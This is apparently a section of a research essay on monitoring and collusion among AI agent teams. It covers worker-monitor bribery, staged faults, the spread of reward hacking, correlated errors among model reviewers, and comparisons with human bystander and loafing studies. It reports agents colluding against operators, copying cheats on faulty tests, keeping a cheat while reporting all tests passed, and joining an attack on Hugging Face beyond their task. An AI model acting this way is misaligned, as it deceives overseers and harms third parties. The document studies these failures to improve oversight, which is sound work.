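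### Collusion, escape and funding

Penalties and bounties can give a worker and its monitor a joint interest in cheating the operator. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) models agents who work in sequence on a project, know things the principal doesn't, and can collude. An author and a reviewer in a repository are in this position.

In the inspection game with a gain of 3 and a penalty of 9, being reported leaves the worker 12 worse off. If the bounty is 5, any bribe between 5 and 12 makes both agents better off than an honest report would. Raising the penalty only increases the bribe the worker is willing to pay. Agarwal and colleagues cite the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, who proposed in 1974 to pay enforcers enough to make collusion irrational. In this game, the bounty would have to be at least 12.

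With a bounty of 12, however, the worker and monitor can profit together if the worker makes a fault on purpose and tells the monitor where to find it. The worker loses 9 and the monitor gains 11, which is the bounty minus the 1 it pays to look, so the two have 2 to share. Preventing staged faults requires a bounty of 10 or less, so with these numbers no bounty rules out both kinds of collusion. The operator would have to make side payments difficult instead, for example by assigning monitors at random and not telling workers who is monitoring them.

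Joint bonuses make collusion even easier. If author and reviewer both earn a bonus when a change enters the main code, the reviewer gains by approving it and needs no bribe. Agents that review each other repeatedly can also exchange lenient reviews without transferring anything. Explicit deals are somewhat less worrying, at least for the models tested in the hierarchical games, where agents honoured only 18% of the vote-for-reward exchanges that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from start to finish. Lenient reviewing may be more stable because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise.

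Penalties also work only if the agent is still there to bear them. Suppose software inspects 25% of changes and the penalty is 10, just enough to deter shirking. If an agent can avoid half of its penalties by returning under a new name, the average penalty falls to 5 and the agent again gains by shirking. A deposit solves this if the operator collects it before the work begins.

Finally, somebody has to pay for the monitoring. Fines could cover the bounties if each fine is at least as large as the bounty, but a monitor funded this way earns nothing when everyone behaves. A group that wants to prevent faults therefore needs to pay for inspections that find none. In a system with one operator, this is an ordinary expense. Separate owners face the original free-rider problem, since each would prefer that the others pay. They can avoid it if they are able to make contributing to the monitor's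 budget a condition of using the repository.

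## Does a filled monitoring role improve results?

In experiments with language-model agents, monitors have helped some groups a great deal, made no difference to others and made a few worse. Yet people who claim that monitoring is under-provided usually assume that more of it would help.

### Reviewers that help and reviewers that do harm

Coding agents seldom check their own work unprompted. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that agents running on seven coding models followed only 6–14% of edits with a recognisable check before making another edit or ending the run. They then compared 17 ways to increase checking. The table shows the average change in the percentage of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and on SWE-bench.

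| Arrangement | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to check, given at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Author rechecks before finishing | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The critic, a second agent on a cheap model, ran its own tests on the finished work and sent its findings to the author agent, which made the repairs. This added 13–25% to costs on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% on SWE-bench, whereas making author agents keep working on a finished task added about 50–75%. Without a critic, the agents failed about 45% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, so there was plenty for one to find.

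Review can also do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model drafted solutions to 116 programming problems, and another read each draft and wrote the final version.

| Author | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
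| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Only 10 of Claude's drafts failed and 106 worked, so a weaker reviewer had far more chances to break a program than to fix one. The reviewers also rewrote the code themselves without being able to run it. A critic that has to send evidence to the author has fewer chances to ruin sound work. An operator with access to both models would have done best to use Claude's drafts without review, which solved more problems than having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts and cost about half as much.

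Some reviewers notice a problem and let it through. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked right but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the reviewer raised a specific concern about how the code worked but passed the patch anyway. In another 106, the reviewer passed the patch without raising any concern.

### Faulty teammates in a kitchen

In coding tests, work pauses while a reviewer reads it. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) instead studied teams that have to monitor each other while they work. Four agents running GPT-5.4 mini made soup in a version of the video game Overcooked. Each had a job, such as delivering tomatoes or serving, and they could chat as they cooked. A game lasted 180 seconds and was scored by the number of soups served.

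In most games, the researchers secretly instructed the agent that delivered tomatoes to misbehave about 30% of the time, in one of three ways:

- A Reneger promised to do one thing and did another.
- A Misallocator took over its teammates' jobs.
- A Disruptor left half-finished ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, which slowed down everyone further along the line.

Together with healthy teams, three kitchen layouts and two versions of the instructions, this made 24 combinations. Heo and colleagues ran each one 30 times, for 720 games in all.

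Teams nearly always worked out who was at fault. They took longest with the Disruptor, first remarking on a problem after about 77 actions, compared with 42 to 47 for the other two. The next table shows how often a team named the faulty agent, and how often a single message both named it and described what had gone wrong. The last column is calculated from the paper's averages.

| Faulty agent | Named | Named and diagnosed in one message | Soups, if named and diagnosed | Soups, if only named |
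|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reneger | 90% | 61% | 6.4 | about 4.8 |
| Misallocator | 88% | 54% | 6.4 | about 5.9 |
| Disruptor | 97% | 31% | 5.0 | about 4.6 |

After detection, teams with a Reneger recovered most clearly and teams with a Disruptor hardly at all. Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on naming the agent and diagnosing the problem in one message, because the kitchen keeps running while agents ask follow-up questions. In 64 of 90 games with a Disruptor, agents repeated a request to it without adding new information. Reprimanding it was useless because its hidden instructions never changed. The others had to work around it, which requires knowing what has gone wrong. In 48% of the corrective messages about Renegers, the speaker said what it would do itself instead of giving the Reneger an order.

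This part of the evidence is only correlational. The researchers didn't control which messages agents sent, and a team that understood the kitchen better would probably both write better messages and serve more soup. A Reneger's broken promise is also easier to describe than a Disruptor's misplaced tomato, whose effects appear several steps later.

### The cost of vigilance

Heo and colleagues varied how strongly they told agents to look for whoever was causing a problem. The weaker instructions told agents to point out bottlenecks and ask the teammate concerned about them. The stronger ones also told agents to identify who was causing a breakdown and address that teammate directly.

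| Team | Soups, weaker instructions | Soups, stronger instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| With a Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| With a Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| With a Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Healthy teams lost 37.5% of their output. Their agents treated ordinary delays as a teammate's failure, and each accusation interrupted the work of both agents.

The gains for faulty teams are less certain than this loss. Elsewhere, for what appear to be the same conditions, the paper reports that teams under the weaker instructions averaged 7.4 soups when healthy, 6.3 with a Misallocator and 4.7 with a Disruptor. Against these averages, the stronger instructions still reduce healthy teams' output by about a third, but they barely help faulty teams.

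Even if the larger gain figures are correct, the stronger instructions would rarely be worth using. They reduce a healthy team's output by 3.0 soups and increase the output of a team with a Disruptor by 2.1, so they raise average output only if more than 59% of teams contain a Disruptor. For Misallocators, the threshold is 67%.

The experiment had no version without monitoring, so it can't show whether the weaker instructions were better than no monitoring. With other models, including Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, Disruptors again did the most damage and took longest to detect. But the researchers tested the stronger instructions only on GPT-5.4 mini, and the size of the loss may be specific to that model or to a game in which every second matters.

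### Warnings

A monitor may achieve more if it speaks to agents before they decide what to do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. One of each problem's tests was wrong, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it. Agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, and many that saw a teammate cheat cheated too.

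In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating. When an honest teammate had also posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule against cheating, only 18 of 84 did. In a separate experiment that varied the number of warnings, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one, and 2 after two. The first warning prevented 49 cases and the second only 10, but preventing 10 may still be well worth the effort of one short message.

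Warnings worked far less well once the system had accepted the cheating. When the shared record marked the teammate's submission as accepted, 82% of warned agents cheated, compared with 20% when the record contained no verdict. Vaid recommends issuing warnings before the system accepts the work. The experiment varied the verdict but not how late the warning came, so a late warning might still work if nobody has approved the work yet. Reversing an approval only partly undid its effect. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had overturned the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

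Rejecting bad work is not enough if other agents can still see it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 submissions that cheated, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read them also cheated. The reviewer was almost perfect by the usual measure, but detecting the cheating did not correct it, as with the unread complaints in the DeepMind case.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The networks included 64 honest agents that either stayed silent or posted warnings. After three rounds, 30% of the other agents were cheating where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings.

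These results are good evidence that honest warnings can help. The experimenter arranged every warning, so the results don't show how often agents would send them on their own. They also don't show what happens when warnings are false. The main warning experiments used only one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a warning would have had nothing to prevent.

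### How much monitoring is enough?

The experiments suggest a simple rule. A check is worth making if:

fault rate × chance of catching and correcting a fault × damage avoided > cost of attention

Monitoring takes the monitor's time, interrupts other agents and creates extra work when alarms are false. A monitor that catches errors without correcting them does not help the group, however high its detection rate.

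Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of the changes in the ten-agent repository contain a serious fault, and that each fault that gets through creates ten tickets' worth of rework for the group. A reviewer notices 80% of faults, and the author corrects 70% of those in time, so one review removes 56% of faults. Reading a change takes 0.15 tickets' worth of work, and false alarms add an average of 0.05. If each reviewer's chance of success doesn't depend on what earlier reviewers missed, the values per change are as follows.

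| Reviewer | Changes still faulty before the review | Tickets saved | Tickets spent | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0.56 | 0.20 | +0.36 |
| Second | 4.4% | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Third | 1.9% | 0.11 | 0.20 | −0.09 |

Two reviewers are the right number here, but none would be needed if only 3% of changes were faulty. Agents that produce fewer faulty changes may therefore need less monitoring, unless the operator also gives them work where faults do more damage.

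False alarms matter more as faults become rarer. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that check whether citations are genuine. If 2% of citations are bad, an agent that investigated every flag would check 5 genuine citations for each bad one it found using the most precise model, and 38 using the least precise. The amount of computation that checking adds also varies widely. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), designs that added planning and verification used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), a far larger increase than the lightweight critic caused in the coding tests.

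Sometimes the best amount of checking is close to zero. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) had one agent propose financial trades and another approve them. In borderline cases, the pair's average payoff fell from 1.64 when the approver audited no proposals to 1.54 when it audited all of them. Fewer than 1% of approved trades broke the rules at any level of auditing, including none. Bańka and Chudziak credit the threat of spot checks with keeping the proposer honest. But when each audit covered a single claim, no proposal failed, which suggests there was little dishonesty to deter.

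The rule leaves out deterrence, which matters if agents would behave worse unmonitored. It also assumes that one fault doesn't lead to others. In Vaid's experiments, other agents copied one agent's misconduct, so correcting it early prevented much more damage than a single bad submission would cause. An operator will also rarely know the fault rate or the damage in advance.

### Monitors that miss the same faults

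The worked example assumes that a second reviewer has an independent chance of finding what the first one missed. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they have the same gaps in their knowledge. If the model wrongly believes that a function handles empty files, every copy is likely to approve code that relies on that behavior. Randomness in text generation and different instructions make copies differ somewhat, but neither supplies knowledge that the model lacks.

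Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, represent this with a discount:

effective catch rate = catch rate × (1 − dependence)

Dependence is 0 if the checker's failures are unrelated to the author's, and 1 if the checker misses everything the author got wrong. The formula is a modelling assumption, but the same discount can apply to a second reviewer that tends to miss the same errors as the first. With a dependence of 0.5, the second reviewer in the repository would save 0.12 tickets per change instead of 0.25. That is less than the 0.20 the group loses by adding the reviewer, so the group would do better with one reviewer.

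In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured how much reviewers' findings overlapped, using 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Separate reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer. A program matched findings to errors, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

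A monitor that uses another company's model is less likely to share the errors of the agents it checks, but it will still share some. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

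Researchers summarise such overlap as an effective number of independent votes. For N judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

However many judges there are, this can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
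| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The first two rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which asked models which of two responses was better. The three leading models were right 91–93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The last row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which asked models whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The sixth to ninth judges together added only 0.2 effective votes.

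These figures are for models answering set questions. Teammates watching each other work may see different things, which would make their mistakes more varied. Operators should also want reviewers to be accurate as well as independent. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones and got 3.8 effective votes, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of the three leading models. In two of Kohli's three main tests, the best single judge clearly beat the whole panel. For the repository, one strong reviewer could be better than a committee of mediocre ones, however varied.

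Shared blind spots also affect which cases a monitor should check. Operators often save effort by checking only the cases on which agents disagree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates the results for nine agents that vote on a yes-or-no question, with a verifier that checks some of the verdicts. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases a shared problem, such as a bad source, misleads most of them.

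If the shared problem makes each agent wrong 80% of the time, checking close votes leaves 7.9% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.1% for the same number of random checks. If it makes them wrong 90% of the time, checking close votes does worse than random checks, leaving 10.0% wrong compared with 9.4%, because the agents then agree on the wrong verdict so often that the verifier rarely checks those cases. Choosing checks by how much error each is expected to remove does better than either method, leaving 6.7% wrong. This requires an estimate of how often the agents all go wrong together, which an operator can't get from the agents' agreement alone.

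## Where comparisons with human teams hold and where they fail

Researchers often describe neglect in AI teams with terms from social psychology, such as diffusion of responsibility, social loafing and the bystander effect. These terms suggest that agent teams fail for the same reasons as human teams, but that depends on what causes each human failing. For example, if people hold back from helping because they fear embarrassment, there is little reason to expect an agent without that fear to do the same.

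### Bystanders to an emergency

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students, each alone in a room, discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one of them seemed to have an epileptic seizure and begged for help. The researchers varied how many other people each student thought were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and tell an assistant.

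In the table, the last column is calculated from the students' individual rates, assuming that bystanders decide independently.

| Bystanders, including the student | Students who reported the seizure before it ended | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one bystander reports it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

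Each student was much less likely to help in a larger group, but the victim was about as likely to get help by the end of the seizure. Larger groups mainly delayed help. Darley and Latané calculated that within 45 seconds, a lone bystander would have helped about half the time, while a group of five would never have helped.

Darley and Latané suggested three reasons for the bystander effect: bystanders share the responsibility, they share any blame, and each can assume that somebody else is already helping. The last reason can apply to AI agents too, because it doesn't depend on human feelings. An agent that can't see the other agents' messages doesn't know whether one of them has already reported a broken build, and a second report may be a waste of time.

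But guilt and embarrassment also seem to have mattered. Many students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were torn between shame at not helping and fear of making fools of themselves.

Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, build a mathematical model on that fear. Suppose that a person thinks each onlooker will disapprove of an attempt to help with probability r. With N people who might object, the chance that at least one does is:

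s = 1 − (1 − r)^N

The person helps if 1 − s − s × x is above zero, where x is the pain of embarrassment divided by the pleasure of having done the right thing. If x is 2, the person helps only when s is below a third. With r at 12%, s is below a third with up to three onlookers but not with four. Ng and Clifton compared the model with 42 studies of bystanders. They limited it to ambiguous situations without physical danger, because earlier research had found that the bystander effect shrinks or reverses when the danger is clear and the witnesses know how to help.

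An AI agent has no embarrassment to avoid, although training could produce a substitute if raters marked models down for needless warnings. Self-interest could still make agents less willing to act as the group grows. If two bystanders each help 62% of the time, the equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma implies that the burden of helping is 38% of what each gains from it. Five bystanders with the same payoffs would each help about 21% of the time, and nobody would help in 30% of cases. Self-interest alone would therefore predict a larger drop than the one Darley and Latané found among students.

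### Language models as bystanders

*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recreated the seizure experiment with agents running on Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024. Each agent played a student with a randomly assigned personality. The table shows how often people and agents helped.

| Group, including the victim | People | Basic agents | Agents that also imagined future events |
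|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 62% | 96% | 62% |
| Six | 31% | 100% | 38% |

Dong and colleagues found no bystander effect in their basic agents. One appeared when they added a module that had agents replay memories and simulate what might happen next. Agents in larger groups then tended to watch what others did. Because the researchers were trying to reproduce human behaviour, the result shows that an agent's design can create a bystander effect but isn't evidence that ordinary agents have one.

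Even the basic agents' record is weak evidence of helpfulness. Helping didn't interfere with any other task, and the model's training data may have included descriptions of this famous experiment. Agents also chose a sequence of six actions from a list, so the simulation couldn't measure delay, which mattered most among people.

In a further test, the researchers made one agent in each group the leader. Group size then no longer made a significant difference, but having a leader introduced another source of delay. Two-thirds of the leaders delegated the job, and most other agents waited for instructions, though they would act if none came.

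A larger study uses the same term for something else. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, asked three models to find an identification code by linking three facts scattered through system logs. The prompt always included a wrong code as a preliminary guess. In most of the 22,500 trials, it also named between one and five fictitious AI auditors and stated that they would evaluate the answer and correct any errors. With two or more auditors, it added that they had all agreed on the wrong code.

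GPT-5.4 yielded most often. The table shows its share of correct answers, with rows for the three benchmarks that supplied background text.

| Background text | No auditors | Two auditors | Five auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, questions for a general assistant | 100% | 43% | 53% |
| SWE-bench, software bugs | 100% | 23% | 37% |
| Multi-Challenge, long conversations | 98% | 9% | 8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell to 59% at worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong code, however many auditors supposedly supported it.

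Shehata and Li call this a bystander effect, but the model had to answer in every trial and could never leave a task to another agent. The pressure was to agree, which is closer to the conformity that the psychologist Solomon Asch studied in the 1950s, when people went along with a group that was plainly wrong. GPT-5.4 also usually did better with five auditors than with two, whereas a bystander effect should get stronger as the group grows.

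The trials with one auditor are a better test of whether a model reduces its effort when someone else will catch its mistakes, because their prompts did not include a claim of agreement on the wrong code. Accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. In the ninth, GPT-5.4 with the Multi-Challenge conversations, accuracy fell from 98% to 25%.

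The results do matter for agents already assigned to monitor. With five auditors on the SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4 often cited the facts that led to the right code and then gave the wrong one. A reviewer in the ten-agent repository might likewise find a fault but not report it after reading that the other agents had approved the change. Auditors from the model's own family reduced accuracy more than mixed groups did, which is another reason to keep reviewers from seeing each other's verdicts.

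### Social loafing

Social loafing means working less hard in a group than alone. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked groups of six male students to clap and cheer as loudly as they could, sometimes alone and sometimes together. Pairs produced 71% of the sound pressure their members could produce separately, groups of four 51%, and groups of six 40%.

Some of this loss had nothing to do with effort, because sound waves partly cancel out and people shout in different directions and at slightly different times. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, using blindfolds and headphones that played recorded shouting to convince students that others were shouting with them when they were actually shouting alone. Psychology Notes HQ's *Social Loafing* reports that effort fell to 82% of the solo level with one imagined partner and 74% with five.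 If the two experiments are comparable, reduced effort explains less than half of the loss in groups of six.

How much of the loss comes from reduced effort depends on the task. Latané and colleagues describe an earlier rope-pulling experiment that used the same trick and found that reduced effort explained nearly all the loss. Karau and Williams (1993) later combined 78 studies and concluded that loafing is "moderate in magnitude and generalizable across tasks and subject populations" (quoted in Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology*).

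In the shouting experiments, the task was tiring and nobody in the group could tell who was holding back. Language-model agents don't tire, and an operator can record everything each of them does. An agent may still stop early because it has a limited number of steps, or because training has rewarded short answers. Zhang and colleagues traced the lazy agent problem in reinforcement learning, which looks very much like loafing, mainly to a formula that gave extra weight to short conversations. Correcting the formula would be much more useful than urging such an agent to try harder.

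Agents in large teams can also be idle for other reasons. The Sonnet 5 agents studied by Paliskara and colleagues, for example, failed their own users too by being inactive. A version of the headphone experiment would help separate the causes. A researcher could ask one agent to review a codebase, tell it in some runs that nine others were reviewing the same code, and compare how many files it opened with and without that message. Any difference would have to come from the belief, since no real teammates would be there to interfere with the agent's work.

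People also cut their effort to avoid being exploited. Simply Psychology describes experiments by Norbert Kerr in which participants worked much less when they thought their partner was capable but lazy, even though the task needed their effort. AI agents could show something like this "sucker effect" without any resentment. In repeated games run by Liu and colleagues, trained models cooperated less when they were shown a longer history, perhaps because it contained more examples of others not contributing.

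### Backup behaviour

Backup behaviour means doing or helping with a teammate's work when that teammate needs it. Porter, Hollenbeck and colleagues studied it in 71 four-person teams running a simulated military command post (*Backing up behaviors in teams*, 2003). Members gave more help when the need was legitimate, meaning that a teammate had been given a heavier workload than the rest and was not slacking. Personality also affected who gave help and who received it.

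*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) draws on this research in a benchmark of 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork. Each model does a task alone, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, then in a team where a teammate causes a problem. The benchmark scores a model only on tasks it can solve alone, so a low score reflects poor teamwork rather than a lack of skill.

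Two of the eight aspects involve backup behaviour. In "taking over", the model inherits work from a weaker model that has cheated on a test or written a false record. To pass, the inheriting model has to check and repair the work, tell the team, and make no false claims about it. In "taking initiative", the team needs something done that is nobody's job, and nobody asks the model to do it.

| Model | Taking over | Taking initiative |
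|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 5% |

The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81% of the takeovers on average, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. In many cases, the model pointed out the cheat but kept it. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, found a line that Kimi K3 had added to satisfy a faulty test. It called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed.

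Showing the new model a record of its predecessor's changes helped more with one kind of cheating than another. An edited test file survived in 1 of 18 runs with the record, compared with 17 of 18 without it. A special case written into the program itself survived in 16 of 24 runs with the record, compared with 22 of 24 without it.

Failures of initiative had a different cause, usually that the model had not noticed the need. In one task, a supplier announced that prices would rise on Monday, the day an absent colleague was due to place an £18,640 order. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue and placed the order early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same notice four times but protected only its own orders. In a closer study of six models, the model never noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures. When models did notice, they acted in 73 of 76 runs.

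This is nearly the opposite of what happened in the seizure experiment, where every student heard the call for help and some hesitated. It suggests agents need reasons to look around more than encouragement to help. Three leading models took the initiative in 92% of runs when they had little else to do, and in 72% when their own work and routine messages kept arriving. Human attention is limited too, but an agent's is limited by how much text it can handle and how many steps it takes. Kimi K3.1 Pro took the initiative less often when it reasoned more, because it opened fewer of the team's files.

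Wu and colleagues count a model as having noticed a problem only if it mentions the problem in a message, so some models may have noticed more than the figures show. The takeover tasks also differ from Porter's experiment in that a model that inherits a session is responsible for the work, whereas Porter's participants had to interrupt their own work for someone else's.

Legitimacy matters for AI agents too, but they may judge it badly. Wu and colleagues report that the OpenAI agents that found a way to communicate in July 2026 later joined an attack on the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. The research organisation METR found that one cause was "a general inclination to help their 'peers'". The agents would have scored highly on a measure that only counted helpful acts.

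### Work that doesn't lead to promotion

In human organisations, the same people often end up with the unrewarded jobs. Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017), in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, studied this with a version of the volunteer's dilemma. Groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. If nobody volunteered, each member earned $1. If someone did, the volunteer earned $1.25 and the other two earned $2 each.

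In mixed groups, women volunteered 48% more often than men. But all-male groups found volunteers about as often as all-female ones, so men did volunteer when no women were present. The researchers concluded that people expected women to volunteer. When another participant could ask one group member to volunteer, women received 44% more requests than men and agreed to 76% of them, compared with 51% for men.

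AI agents don't have careers, but this mechanism needs only a visible difference between members and an expectation about who will yield. Mixed teams of models have both, and in Guo and colleagues' mixed Cleanup team, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the work. If agents or their operators learn that one model rarely refuses, they will probably send it more requests.

In a human team, an unequal division of support work is unfair to whoever misses a promotion because of it. An operator that owns all the agents in a system has no reason to mind if one of them does all the reviewing, provided that it has time and does the job well. If the agents have separate owners, the owner of the agent that does the reviewing bears the loss. That owner can stop the agent from helping by changing one line of its instructions, which no human employer can do with an employee.

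Something like career pressure can also emerge if operators keep the agents that close the most tickets and replace the rest. Agents that spend their time helping others would then disappear from the population, even though none of the agents has career ambitions.

### Punishing free-riders

People often spend their own money to punish group members who don't contribute. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had people play a public goods game in groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each token contributed to the shared pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member. When the researchers formed new groups every round, people contributed an average of 19% of their tokens without punishment and 58% with it. In groups that stayed together, the figures were 38% and 85%.

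Punishment is more surprising when the groups change each round, because the punisher pays for it and the better behaviour that follows mostly benefits strangers. Fehr and Gächter suggested that free-riding makes cooperators angry enough to punish anyway.

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose in each of 30 rounds between a group with sanctions and one without. About a third started in the group with sanctions, but by the end more than nine in ten had joined it, and they contributed almost everything. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted this experiment for language models, most of which preferred rewards.

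If anger is what overcomes second-order free-riding among people, groups of AI agents may lack what makes punishment work. Models can imitate indignation, as some of the whistleblowers in the DeepMind run seemed to, but those agents had no way to punish anyone, so we can't tell from that run whether they would have given up anything to punish others.

When one operator runs all the agents, punishment doesn't depend on anger, because software can impose a fixed penalty for every skipped review without escalation or favoritism. The lack of anger matters more when agents have separate owners. People bring a willingness to punish into any group they join, but an owner has little reason to have its agent use resources to punish other owners' agents.

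### Free-riding through an agent

Owners also complicate the comparison, because a generous agent may be serving a selfish person. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) explored this in a simulation with no human participants. The "people" in it were simple strategies, each with a probability of contributing, that evolved by copying and mutation. Each condition ran for 10,000 generations, according to The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*.

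Each player faced a linear public goods game with k neighbours, so contributing was in a player's own interest only if the multiplier r was at least k + 1, which is 5 in a group of five. The researchers replaced some neighbours with AI agents under three policies.

When the agents always contributed, the players behaved no differently, because a player still lost just as much by adding its own token.

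In the second version, each player controlled how often the agents around it contributed. The players evolved to keep their own tokens and make those agents contribute. This result depended on the assumption that the agents paid for their own contributions. Hintze and Adami give the example of a driver who programs other cars to yield and loses no time when they wait. An owner who had to pay for its agent's contributions would lose by them just as it would by its own, so it should set the agent to free-ride too. Owners usually pay for the computing time their agents spend on code review, so in the repository they probably have an incentive to make their agents selfish.

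In the third version, the agents copied the player. If a share ρ of its k neighbours are copying agents, a player that contributes adds its own token and also causes ρ × k others to arrive. Contributing pays when:

r ≥ (k + 1) / (ρ × k + 1)

| Share of neighbours that copy the player | Multiplier needed in a group of five |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

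At the multiplier of 1.6 used in several of the language-model experiments, it would be enough for three of four neighbours to copy. But the agents in the simulation copied perfectly, and they too gave up whatever they contributed. A real agent would have to find out whether another owner's agent had reviewed carefully before deciding whether to match it.

### Differences that change the problem

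The table lists the main differences between human and AI teams and what each is likely to change.

| | People | AI agents | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Dull work becomes harder to keep up | They don't tire, but every step uses computing time | Routine checks need a budget, not motivation |
| Career | Unrewarded work can delay promotion | They have none, though operators may keep high scorers | Selection can still remove helpful agents |
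| Reputation | It follows a person between jobs | It often ends with the run | Shame and gratitude have little effect |
| Preferences | They are fairly stable | Prompts, training and owners determine them | An operator can create or remove selfishness |
| Variety | Members differ | Many teams consist of copies | All members may miss the same need |
| Adding a monitor | A firm has to hire and train someone | An operator starts another copy | Good reviewers and their blind spots both multiply |
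| Attention | Other work and stress narrow it | Context and computing limits narrow it | Busy agents miss work that nobody owns |
| Anger | It motivates costly punishment | They have none to rely on | Somebody has to arrange the sanctions |

The seizure experiment shows how much variety matters. If five bystanders each help 31% of the time and decide independently, the victim gets help in 84% of cases. If the five were copies that always made the same choice, the victim would get help in only 31%. Actual AI copies fall somewhere in between, since the DeepMind agents shared a model and still reacted to cheating in different ways.

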